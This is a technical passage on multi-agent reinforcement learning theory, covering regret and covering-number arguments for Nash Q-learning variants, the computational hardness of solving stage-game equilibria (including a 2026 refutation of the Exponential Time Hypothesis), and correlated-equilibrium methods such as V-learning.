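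The equilibrium of one game is still nearly an equilibrium of the other. At $t=-0.01$, two cooperating players get 0.99 each, and either could gain only 0.01 by defecting. So a small change in payoffs barely changes how much a player can gain by deviating from a given policy, even if it changes the equilibrium value a lot.

Zero-sum games do not have this problem, because if no entry of the payoff table rises by more than $\eta$, the amount player 1 can guarantee also rises by at most $\eta$.

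### Rounding the tables inside the algorithm

Xie and colleagues faced this difficulty in two-player zero-sum games with linear features. Their algorithm, Optimistic Minimax Value Iteration (OMNI-VI), fits an upper and a lower Q-function by regression. When it controls both players, it combines the two functions in a general-sum stage game, as VI-ULCB does, so the equilibrium value can jump even though the Markov game is zero-sum. They call standard covering arguments "fundamentally insufficient" here.

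The remedy is to use the finite list in the algorithm as well as in the proof:

1. The program rounds the weights and the matrix behind each table to a fixed grid, which changes no Q-value by more than $\eta$.
2. It computes a CCE of the rounded stage game.
3. The players draw their actions from this CCE, and the program averages the original, unrounded tables under it to get the state values.

The set of rounded tables is finite, and each pair of them determines one policy. Under a given policy, two tables that differ by at most $\eta$ have averages that differ by at most $\eta$. The policy can still change abruptly, but only among finitely many policies, so the proof can apply its error bound to each one. The number of pairs is the square of the number of rounded tables, so its logarithm is twice as large and still of order $d^2$.

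A CCE of the rounded game is a CCE of the original game up to an error of $2\eta$. With $\eta=1/(KH)$, this error adds at most $8/K$ to the bound on the gap in any episode. Rounding takes about $d^2$ operations, and the program doesn't need to store the grid.

The total gap over all episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, where $T=KH$ is the number of steps played. In terms of the number of episodes $K$, this is $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, the same as for LSVI-UCB. A second version of OMNI-VI controls only player 1, against an arbitrary opponent. Its regret measures how far player 1's reward falls short of the equilibrium value. This version needs only the upper table, so its stage games are zero-sum, and it achieves the same rate without rounding.

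Xie and colleagues leave open whether a cleverer proof could do without rounding when the algorithm controls both players.

### What NQOVI's lemma covers

NQOVI does not round. In the March 2023 version, the covering lemma of Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo concerns value functions of the form

$$V_i(s)=\max_{\nu}\;\mathbb E_{a_i\sim\nu,\;a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}(s)}\,Q_i(s,a),$$

where $Q_i$ is an optimistic Q-function and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policy. At a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, player $i$'s value does have this form. The proof then compares two such functions with different weights and matrices but the same $\pi_{-i}$. Player $i$ faces an ordinary maximization in both, so the single-agent argument applies and gives a logarithm of order $d^2$.

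This is correct if $\pi_{-i}$ is fixed in advance. But NQOVI recomputes all players' strategies in every episode, so two of its value functions generally involve different policies for the opponents.

The lemma's bound is false if $\pi_{-i}$ may be any policy. Suppose the Q-values in all $S$ states are the two-by-two game's payoffs, which can be represented with only four features, one for each joint action. Player 1's best reply earns 2 in states where player 2 plays L and 1 in states where player 2 plays R. Choosing L or R separately in each state produces $2^S$ value functions, and any two of them differ by 1 in at least one state. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore at least of order $S$, and infinite in a continuous state space, but the lemma's bound does not contain $S$.

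With a fixed rule for selecting equilibria, NQOVI cannot produce all of these functions, because the weights and the matrix determine its policies. But equilibrium values can jump when the weights change slightly, so even a fine grid over the weights may not give a close approximation to every value function that NQOVI can produce. The lemma therefore does not give the error bound that the rest of the proof relies on. The theorem may still be true, and the conference version, also from 2023, may treat this step differently.

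The proof also uses equilibrium to show that the estimates are optimistic, and that use is sound because it involves only one table at a time. The covering step compares equilibria of different tables, as Hu and Wellman's convergence proof did. Their assumption about global optimal points and saddle points would repair the covering step, but NQOVI is meant to work without that assumption.

### Two ways to repair the bound

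The following calculations adapt the arguments above to NQOVI. They do not come from either paper.

The first repair changes only the size of the algorithm's bonus and requires a finite number of states, $S$. A value function is then a list of $S$ numbers between 0 and $H$, so the proof can cover all such lists, as Multi-Nash-VI's proof does. The logarithm of the cover's size is of order $S$, so $\beta$ must be of order $H\sqrt{d+S}$. NQOVI's bonus is already large enough if $S$ is at most about $d^2$. In larger games, the bound again depends on the number of states.

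The second repair is to round NQOVI's tables as OMNI-VI does. The solver must follow a fixed rule, so that it always returns the same equilibrium for the same rounded game. A solver that starts from the previous episode's answer could violate this. Player $i$'s value now depends on every player's table, because all of them affect the equilibrium. The tables have $n$ separate weight vectors but share one matrix, so the logarithm of the number of combinations is of order

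$$nd+d^2.$$

An exact Nash equilibrium of the rounded stage game is a $2\eta$-Nash equilibrium of the original one. Optimism can therefore fail by up to $2\eta$ per step, or $2H\eta$ per episode. With $\eta=H/K$, this adds at most $2H^2$ to the regret over all $K$ episodes, or 200 for $H=10$.

The bonus becomes $\beta\approx H\sqrt{d^2+nd}$. The table shows the numbers of episodes this gives in the clipped version of the proof, with six players, $d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$.

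| Covering argument | Episodes | 100 states | 1,000,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQOVI's lemma, if it applied | $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ | $10^7$ |
| All value functions, no rounding | $d(d+S)H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.1\cdot10^7$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Rounding with a fixed selection rule | $d^2(d+n)H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.6\cdot10^7$ | $1.6\cdot10^7$ |

Rounding thus preserves the main benefit of features, a bound that does not depend on the number of states. It at most doubles the bound if there are no more players than features ($n \le d$). This is the usual case, since a feature map that distinguishes every player's actions needs at least one feature per player. Players can outnumber features when, for instance, rewards depend only on the share of players who choose each option. The bound then grows in proportion to $n$, while in NQOVI's theorem $n$ appears directly only in a logarithm.

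### A published bound for many players

*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (November 2025) contains a covering argument of this kind for $n$ players. It cites NQOVI's regret bound as the best for multi-player games without robustness and does not comment on the lemma. But for its own algorithm, it repeats Xie and colleagues' warning about unstable equilibria and adopts their rounding step. The algorithm rounds all $n$ players' Q-functions together and computes a CCE of the rounded game. Because the original and rounded tables share the same policy, a list that covers the Q-functions also covers the CCE values.

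The logarithm in this paper is of order $nd+d$, without the $d^2$ that NQOVI would need. The difference comes from the bonus, which is

$$\beta_i\sum_{j=1}^d\phi_j\sqrt{(\Lambda^{-1})_{jj}}$$

and so depends only on the $d$ diagonal entries of the matrix. The algorithm uses this form because it estimates the worst case separately for each feature.

The diagonal bonus gives a smaller covering number, but it may never approach zero. Suppose there are two features and the players always take a joint action with features (½, ½). After 99 observations, NQOVI's bonus for this action is about $0.10\beta$, while the diagonal bonus is about $0.71\beta$ and will stay there. The data reveal only the sum of the two weights, but the diagonal bonus measures the uncertainty about each weight separately. The paper uses such an example to prove that the sum of the bonuses can grow in proportion to $K$. Its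 regret bound therefore requires additional assumptions to ensure that the observed features keep varying in every direction.

Under these assumptions, the stated regret is of order $dH\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\sqrt K$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest shift in the transition probabilities that any player guards against. This expression holds for a constant number of players $n$, but the $nd$ in the covering number makes $\beta_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{nd}$, so the full bound also grows with $\sqrt n$.

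## How costly is it to solve an equilibrium at every stage?

The bounds on the number of episodes assume an exact stage solver and ignore its running time. The total running time of the solver is the number of stage games multiplied by the time each one takes, which depends on how accurate the solution has to be.

### Counting the stage games

Multi-Nash-VI, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, solves $SH$ stage games before every episode, while the number that NQOVI solves grows as play continues. In episode $k$, the regression at each step needs the equilibrium value of the next state from each of the $k-1$ earlier episodes. The last step needs none, because nothing follows it. Over $K$ episodes, this adds up to

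$$(H-1)\sum_{k=1}^{K}(k-1)=\frac{(H-1)K(K-1)}{2}$$

stage games, or roughly $HK^2/2$. For $H=10$ and $K=10^4$, the exact figure is about $4.5\cdot10^8$. Choosing the actions during play adds only $HK=10^5$.

Following Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo's pseudocode literally would mean solving only about $1.9\cdot10^5$ games in the same run, but the guarantee requires the larger count. Even then, 10,000 episodes are too few for the guarantee to be informative. With $d=10$, even the clipped regret bound is about 316,000, while regret can never exceed $HK=100{,}000$.

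In the grid experiment of Prasad and colleagues, Nash Q-learning took about 3.6 milliseconds per iteration, which gives a rough estimate of the time to solve one game. The table uses this estimate for two players with ten actions each, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The tabular algorithms have 100 states, and NQOVI has ten features and a continuous state space. As before, the episode counts ignore constants and logarithms.

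| Algorithm | Episodes | Stage games | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Nash-VI | $10^{10}$ | $10^{13}$ | 1,100 years |
| Multi-Nash-VI, replanning rarely | $10^{10}$ | $2\cdot10^9$ | 3 months |
| Multi-VI-Zero | $10^{10}$ | 1,000 | 4 seconds |
| NQOVI | $10^7$ | $4.5\cdot10^{14}$ | 51,000 years |
| NQOVI, replanning rarely | $10^7$ | $2\cdot10^{11}$ | 24 years |

The rows with rare replanning use the determinant-doubling rule of LSVI-UCB++. Between updates, the old bonus is at most $\sqrt2$ times the bonus an up-to-date matrix would give, so the rule at most doubles the number of episodes in the bound. NQOVI would replan at most $dH\log_2(K+1)$ times, about 2,300 times in the example. In the tabular case, the corresponding rule is to replan when any entry's visit count has doubled.

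If NQOVI's state space is finite, the program can also solve each state's game once each time it replans, then look up the answer when needed. With 100 states, this leaves about 2.3 million games to solve, which takes a little over two hours.

### How accurate each solution must be

Suppose the stage solver returns strategies from which no player can gain more than $\eta$ in the stage game. The backward induction that proved exact equilibria sufficient still works, with an error that grows at each step. If a player can gain at most $(H-h)\eta$ by deviating from step $h+1$ onwards, then deviating from step $h$ gains at most

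$$\eta+(H-h)\eta=(H-h+1)\eta.$$

At the first step, the bound is $H\eta$. This is tight, because a player who passes up a gain of $\eta$ at every step loses exactly $H\eta$ in total if the choice never affects the next state.

An overall gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $\eta\le\varepsilon/H$. Since the payoffs in a stage game can be as large as $H$, the solver's error can be at most $\varepsilon/H^2$ of the payoff range. In the example, the solver may leave a player able to gain 0.1 by deviating, on a scale of 0 to 10, which is 1%. A designer can relax this a little by capping the Q-values at step $h$ at $H-h+1$, the most that a player can still collect. A relative error of $\rho$ in every game then adds up to a gap of $\rho(H+\dots+2+1)=\rho H(H+1)/2$, so an error of 1.8% is small enough in the example.

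The same error appears in the learning proofs, where the estimates may fall below the best-response values by $\eta$ per step. As in the robust zero-sum bound, this adds $HK\eta$ to the regret, so $\eta$ must shrink like $1/\sqrt K$ to keep the bound of order $\sqrt K$.

### Lemke–Howson follows a path

The standard exact method for two players is the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964. It assigns a label to each action of each player. A pair of strategies has an action's label if the action is unused or is a best reply to the other player's strategy. A pair that has every label is a Nash equilibrium, because every action in use is then a best reply.

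The algorithm starts from an artificial position in which neither player puts weight on any action, so every action is unused and every label is present. It drops one label and shifts weight until it picks up another. If that is the missing label, the algorithm has found an equilibrium. Otherwise the new label is a duplicate, because its action is both unused and a best reply, and the algorithm drops the older copy and continues.

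If we give up the label of player 1's L in the two-by-two game from the background section, player 1 puts weight on L until L becomes a best reply for player 2. Player 2's L now has its label twice, so player 2 starts to put weight on it. This makes L a best reply for player 1, which restores the missing label and gives the equilibrium "both L". Giving up the label of player 2's L gives the same result, and giving up either player's R gives "both R". None of the four starts leads to the mixed equilibrium. A program that always gives up the same label returns the same equilibrium each time it solves the same game, which is the kind of fixed selection rule that the rounding repair for NQOVI requires.

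Apart from ties, each position on the path has one way forward and one way back, so the path can't run into itself. Since there are finitely many positions, it must end at an equilibrium. But *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) constructs games with $N$ actions per player in which the path has on the order of $1.43^N$ steps, whichever label the algorithm drops. For $N=100$, that is more than $10^{15}$ steps.

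### What PPAD-completeness means

The class PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding the end of such a path. Its defining problem, End-of-a-Line, uses a graph with up to $2^m$ nodes, and two small circuits compute the successor and predecessor of any node. Given one node that starts a path, the task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist, but even with small circuits, the path from the known start may pass through $10^{30}$ nodes when $m=100$.

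PPAD contains every search problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate into End-of-a-Line. Lemke–Howson is in essence such a translation for two-player games. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can also translate any End-of-a-Line problem into a three-player game whose equilibria reveal an answer. Chen and Deng extended this to two players. Finding a Nash equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time stage solver for general games would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time. By contrast, a linear program is enough to find a CCE.

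Finding an equilibrium of a stage game is unlikely to be NP-hard, because one always exists, but requiring a particular equilibrium can make the problem NP-hard. *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Gilboa and Zemel, 1989) shows that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff is NP-hard. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff at each stage is therefore harder than finding an arbitrary one.

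Accepting small errors does not remove the difficulty. Chen, Deng and Teng (2009) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that the problem stays PPAD-complete when the relative error is $N^{-c}$, for any constant $c>0$. Nash Q-learning needs a relative accuracy of $\varepsilon/H^2$, so the theorem covers its stage games if the horizon $H$ grows as a power of the number of actions. The theorem does not apply when $H$ and $\varepsilon$ stay fixed as the number of actions grows, and faster methods exist for that case.

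With three or more players, an exact equilibrium may require irrational probabilities. In a two-player game, the condition that makes player 1 indifferent between two actions is linear in player 2's probabilities, so the solutions are fractions if the payoffs are. With three players, the condition contains products of two players' probabilities, and Nash gave a three-player game whose only equilibrium is irrational. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) shows that computing strategies close to an exact equilibrium appears to be harder than any problem in PPAD. Regret bounds need only strategies with a small gap, and finding those is still a problem in PPAD. But the theorems for Multi-Nash-VI and NQOVI assume an exact solver, and for three or more players a program that works with fractions can't always provide one, in which case the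 bound should include the extra $HK\eta$.

### Fast approximations are too coarse

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies*, found a method that is faster than exponential at any fixed accuracy. Take an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and draw $k$ actions at random from each player's strategy. If each player then picks uniformly from their own sample, all payoffs stay close to their equilibrium values, and for

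$$k\ge\frac{12\ln N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

some pair of samples is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The solver doesn't know the exact equilibrium, but it can try every pair of samples of this size. This takes time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

The method is useless for small games. With ten actions and the 1% accuracy needed in the example, $k$ is about 276,000, and there are more than $10^{86}$ pairs of samples.

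Polynomial-time methods exist for coarser approximations. The simplest, by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, guarantees a gap of 1/2 on payoffs between 0 and 1:

1. Choose any action $a$ for player 1.
2. Let player 2 play a best reply $b$ to $a$.
3. Let player 1 play $a$ half the time and a best reply to $b$ the other half.

Player 1 plays a best reply half the time, and in the other half plays an action to which player 2's action is a best reply. Tsaknakis and Spirakis lowered the guaranteed approximation error to about 0.339 in 2007, and *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) lowered it to just above 1/3.

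A guarantee that allows a relative error of 1/3 in every stage game is too weak for Nash Q-learning. With capped Q-values and $H=10$, it allows an overall gap of $55/3\approx18$, although no gap can exceed 10. The resulting bound is informative only for horizons of up to four steps. Actual errors may be much smaller than the worst case, and a program can measure them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will be small.

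### Whether the 2026 refutation changes this

Besides the bound on queries, Rubinstein's 2016 article contains a bound on computing time. For some small constant accuracy, it says, a two-player game with $N$ actions each takes time

$$N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that goes to zero as $N$ grows. This nearly matches the method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. The bound assumes an "Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD": End-of-a-Line with circuits of total size $s$ takes time $2^s$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

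The name comes from an older hypothesis about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) said that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

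$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions, as OpenAI's does.

How much another problem gains depends on how many variables its 3-SAT encoding needs. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses graph problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural encoding of connectedness needs about $n\log n$ variables, so the new running time is no longer subexponential in $n$.

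End-of-a-Line has a more compact encoding. It uses one variable per gate, with a few conditions on each, to express that a node is an end of a path other than the known start. The number of variables is proportional to $s$, so the new algorithms solve the problem in time $2^{O(s\log\log s/\sqrt{\log s})}$. This is less than $2^{cs}$ for every $c>0$ once $s is large enough, so a version of Rubinstein's hypothesis that required $2^{cs}$ time would now be false.

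The new algorithms don't refute Rubinstein's version, because it allows for logarithmic factors and they save less than one such factor. His conclusion doesn't change either. His construction turns circuits of size $s$ into a game with $N=2^{s^{1/2+o(1)}}$ actions, so $s=(\log N)^{2-o(1)}$. A running time of $2^{s^{1-o(1)}}$ for End-of-a-Line therefore becomes $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$ for the game, where the $o(1)$ term already covers the saving.

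To remove the support, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to save a fixed power in the exponent, with a running time such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$. That would also refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider this hypothesis still plausible and prove that it holds exactly when no 3-SAT algorithm runs in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) also notes that the new algorithms do not save a fixed power. Rubinstein's assumption is stronger than the Satisfiability Hypothesis, since the encoding above would turn any refutation of the hypothesis into a refutation of his assumption. The fall of ETH is still a reason to trust his assumption less, because much of its appeal came from the analogy with ETH.

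Another result relied directly on ETH. *Approximating the Best Nash Equilibrium in $n^{o(\log n)}$-Time Breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2015) showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria with nearly the highest total payoff would solve 3-SAT in time of about $2^{\sqrt n}$. The title's appeal to ETH is no longer convincing, but the argument still holds because a 3-SAT algorithm that fast would far outpace the 2026 algorithms and would also refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

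The new algorithms don't affect PPAD-completeness, which means that certain problems translate into one another and doesn't depend on how long any of them takes to solve. The algorithms also don't help in practice. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that no algorithm of the type it studies gains anything for general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

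### Small games are affordable

These hardness results concern games whose size grows, but many applications have only a few actions per player. In those, support enumeration can find an exact equilibrium by brute force, trying possible pairs of supports, where a strategy's support is the set of actions it plays with positive probability. For each pair, the solver solves a small system of linear equations to find probabilities for each player that make all actions in the other player's support equally good. It then checks that no probability is negative and that no action outside the supports gives a higher payoff.

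Apart from ties, both players' supports in an equilibrium have the same size, so the number of guesses is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom Nk^2=\binom{2N}{N}-1.$$

| Actions per player | Pairs of supports | Time at a million pairs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 184,755 | 0.2 seconds |
| 20 | $1.4\cdot10^{11}$ | 38 hours |
| 30 | $1.2\cdot10^{17}$ | 3,700 years |

These are worst cases. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2008), in *Simple Search Methods for Finding a Nash Equilibrium*, tried small supports first and found that this works well on many standard classes of games. If both players' supports are of equal size and have at most two actions, there are only 2,125 pairs to check with ten actions per player and 36,500 with twenty.

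With more players, even games with small action sets take a lot of computation to solve. Six players with ten actions each have about $10^{18}$ combinations of supports, and each combination leads to polynomial equations instead of linear ones. Every player's payoff table has a million entries, so just reading the game takes six million operations. NQOVI must also compute these entries from the features before the solver can start.

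### Reusing and predicting equilibria

Stage games in the same state change little from one visit to the next. In the two-by-two game, "both L" stays an exact equilibrium as long as no entry changes by more than 1/2, because each player would lose at least 1 by deviating. *Accelerating Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Equilibrium Transfer* (Hu, Gao and An, 2015) reports that, in some states, more than 90% of the games on successive visits during learning had the same or similar equilibria.

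Equilibrium transfer keeps the old equilibrium if no player could gain more than a small amount by deviating from it in the new game, and calls the solver otherwise. With two players and ten actions each, this check needs only about 200 multiplications to find what every action would earn. In grid-world, soccer and wall games, the method cut learning time by up to 96.7% and raised average rewards. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020) later combined it with Nash Q-learning to manage energy systems.

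The permitted gain plays the role of $\eta$ in the error calculation, so a threshold of $\varepsilon/H$ adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the gap. For the same $\varepsilon$, a horizon ten times longer requires a threshold ten times smaller and more calls to the solver.

A neural network can also learn to predict equilibria. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?*, prove that a network trained on enough games performs about as well on new games from the same distribution. They also use its predictions as starting points for conventional solvers, which then finish sooner. Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022), in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*, train a network for all games of a given shape without any solved examples. This approach is harder to apply to stage games because their distribution shifts as the Q-values improve. The program can run the same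 quick check on each prediction and use an exact solver when the prediction fails.

Multi-Nash-VI's regret proof allows both shortcuts. Its bonus covers every possible value function, so it doesn't matter how the solver arrives at its answer. The rounding repair for NQOVI needs a fixed rule for selecting an equilibrium. Equilibrium transfer violates this requirement unless it reuses an equilibrium only when the rounded game is identical. A network whose weights stay fixed during learning satisfies the requirement, even with the check and the fallback, provided the exact solver is deterministic. If the network keeps training on the games that come up during learning, its answers change and the proof no longer applies.

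## What is gained and lost by settling for correlated equilibria?

The hardness results for stage games concern Nash equilibria. A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium of each stage game, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players' actions. Some newer algorithms for learning correlated equilibria do not solve stage games, and the number of episodes they need no longer grows with the number of joint actions.

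### Correlated Q-learning

Greenwald and Hall (2003), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, kept Hu and Wellman's update but valued the next state by a correlated equilibrium (CE) of its stage game. The unknowns are the probabilities $\sigma(a)$ of the joint actions. Besides adding up to 1, they must satisfy

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\big(Q_i(a_i,a_{-i})-Q_i(a'_i,a_{-i})\big)\ge 0$$

for every player $i$ and every pair of actions $a_i$ and $a'_i$. This means that a player who hears the recommendation $a_i$ cannot gain by playing $a'_i$ instead. The inequalities are linear in $\sigma$, so the program can also search for the best equilibrium by some criterion. Finding the CE with the highest total payoff takes one linear program, whereas the same task for Nash equilibria is NP-hard.

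Greenwald and Hall tried four selection rules. In the two-by-two game from the background section, they give different results:

| Rule | What it maximizes | Result in the two-by-two game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | Any mixture of "both L" and "both R", for a total of 3 |
| Egalitarian | The lowest payoff | "Both L" and "both R" half the time each, for 1.5 each |
| Republican | The highest payoff of any player | "Both L" or "both R" |
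| Libertarian | Each player's own payoff, with each player following their part of their favourite equilibrium | Player 1 plays L, player 2 plays R, and both get 0 |

The utilitarian rule still leaves player 1's value anywhere between 1 and 2, depending on how the solver breaks ties. With the libertarian rule, learners can again select different equilibria and fail to coordinate.

The experiments used three small grid games and a version of soccer. One grid game rewarded coordination, another resembled the two-by-two game, and the third was a multi-step version of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. The Q-values of all four variants converged in the grid games. In soccer, which is zero-sum, correlated Q-learning reached the same values as minimax-Q, while ordinary Q-learning did not converge.

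Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, point out that Greenwald and Hall did not prove that correlated Q-learning converges. The keep-or-send game rules out a general convergence result. Only one player acts in each of its states, so a correlated equilibrium of the stage game is that player's best action, and correlated Q-learning goes through the same cycle as Nash Q-learning.

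The linear program also has one unknown per joint action. With six players and ten actions each, that is a million unknowns, although there are only 540 inequalities between actions. The learner still has to estimate every entry of the tables. Switching Multi-Nash-VI's solver from Nash to correlated equilibria saves computing time but doesn't reduce the number of episodes the algorithm needs.

### What the shared signal does

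In the two-by-two game, a public coin toss between "both L" and "both R" is worth 1.5 to each player. Without the coin, the players draw independently from their marginals, so each gets 0.75 and either could gain 0.25 by deviating. Players can therefore use a correlated policy only if they share a random signal when they play.

A signal can also achieve more than taking turns between Nash equilibria. Mao and Başar use the game of hawk and dove:

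| | Player 2 plays Dove | Player 2 plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays Dove** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Player 1 plays Hawk** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

No Nash equilibrium of this game gives the players more than 6 in total. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than Hawk–Hawk at random and tells each player only their own action. A player who hears "Dove" expects the other to play Dove or Hawk with equal probability, so either action earns 2.5 on average. A player who hears "Hawk" knows that the other will play Dove, and gets 5 by playing Hawk, compared with 4 for switching to Dove. Both therefore follow the advice, and the total averages 6.67. The advice must stay private here, because a player who learned that both had heard "Dove" would switch to Hawk.

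The coarse version (CCE) can direct players to take a plainly bad action. Add a third action W to the two-by-two game. A player who takes W gets −1 whatever the other does, and a player who takes L or R against W gets 0, so W is always worse than both L and R. Now let the signal select "both L" 40% of the time, "both R" 40% and "both W" 20%. Each player earns $0.4\cdot2+0.4\cdot1-0.2=1$ on average by following the signal, but would earn at most 0.8 by committing to a single action in advance, so this is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a player told to play W would gain by playing L or R instead.

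### V-learning

V-learning avoids the table of joint actions. Bai and colleagues introduced it for two-player zero-sum games in 2020. In 2021, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, Song and colleagues, and Mao and Başar independently extended it to general-sum games with many players. For each state and step, player $i$ stores a value $V_{i,h}(s)$, which starts at its maximum of $H-h+1$, and a distribution over their own actions, which starts uniform. On the $t$-th visit to state $s$ at step $h$, the player does the following:

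1. The player draws an action from the distribution and observes their own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.

2. The player updates the value, without letting it exceed $H-h+1$:

$$V_{i,h}(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)V_{i,h}(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{i,h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),\qquad\alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},\quad\beta_t=c\sqrt{\frac{H^3A_i\iota}{t}}.$$

3. The player reports the loss $(H-r-V_{i,h+1}(s'))/H$ to a bandit algorithm, which adjusts the distribution.

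A bandit algorithm chooses one action per round and observes only that action's loss. V-learning needs an adversarial bandit algorithm, which keeps its average loss close to that of the best fixed action even if an opponent sets the losses. It needs this guarantee because the other players' policies keep changing. In the version of Bai and colleagues, the algorithm roughly divides the observed loss by the probability of the chosen action and records zero for all other actions. For example, a loss of 0.6 from an action with probability 0.2 counts as 3. This gives the right average for every action. The algorithm then shifts probability towards actions with low accumulated losses.

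The players never compute an equilibrium of a stage game, but one emerges from the bandit guarantee. Let $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t$ be the joint policies on the first $t$ visits to a state, $w_j$ the weight that the learning rate gives to visit $j$, and $q_i^j(a)$ player $i$'s reward plus the expected estimated value of the next state. The guarantee for player $i$ is

$$\sum_jw_j\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^j}\,q_i^j(a)\;\ge\;\max_{a_i'}\sum_jw_j\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^j}\,q_i^j(a_i',a_{-i})-\xi_t,$$

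where $\xi_t$ is of order $H\sqrt{HA_i/t}$. This is the definition of a CCE with an error of $\xi_t$. In each $\pi^j$ the players randomize independently, but if they later pick the same $j$ at random, their actions are correlated.

The number of episodes follows from the formula in the zero-sum section. There is one table entry per state, so $m=S$, and the bonus has to cover $\xi_t$, so $c=H^3A_i$. Jin and colleagues prove that the output is an $\varepsilon$-CCE after about

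$$\frac{H^5S\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Song and colleagues have the same leading term, and Mao and Başar's is larger by a factor of $H$. To find a CE, each bandit algorithm must also do well against every rule that replaces its actions by others, such as "play R whenever you would have played L". This multiplies the bound of Jin and colleagues by another $\max_iA_i$. The table uses the earlier example with $H=10$, $S=100$, ten actions per player and $\varepsilon=1$.

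| Players | Nash equilibrium, Multi-Nash-VI | CE, V-learning | CCE, V-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{10}$ | $10^9$ | $10^8$ |
| 6 | $10^{14}$ | $10^9$ | $10^8$ |
| 10 | $10^{18}$ | $10^9$ | $10^8$ |

V-learning's bound depends on the number of players only through a logarithm, whereas the lower bound for Nash equilibrium is exponential in that number. The logarithmic factor $\iota$ is still not negligible, because the full CCE theorem of Song and colleagues has a second term of $H^4S\iota^3/\varepsilon$. In the six-player example, $\iota$ is about 40, so this term is $6\cdot10^{10}$, which is larger than the leading term of $4\cdot10^9$.

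V-learning also requires much less information than Nash Q-learning, in which each learner must observe everyone's actions and rewards. In V-learning, each player observes only the state and their own actions and rewards, and Mao and Başar note that players need not even know that others exist.

### What V-learning hands over

Like the certified policies of optimistic Nash Q-learning, the output policy repeatedly picks a training episode at random and follows the policy from that episode. But it picks from past visits to a state rather than to a state and joint action. Jin and colleagues give all players the same random seed before play starts, so they always pick the same episode without further communication.

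The guarantee assumes that a deviating player does not use the seed. A player who reads the seed and knows the stored policies also knows which distributions the others are about to use, and may gain more than $\varepsilon$ by responding to them. Sharing the seed therefore suits programs that follow their instructions. Among self-interested players, a mediator would have to keep the seed secret and tell each player only their own action. The target would also have to be a CE, because players may want to deviate from a CCE once they know their recommended actions.

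V-learning does not let the designer choose the equilibrium either. Correlated Q-learning can select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff at each stage, but the players in V-learning get whichever equilibrium their bandit algorithms produce.

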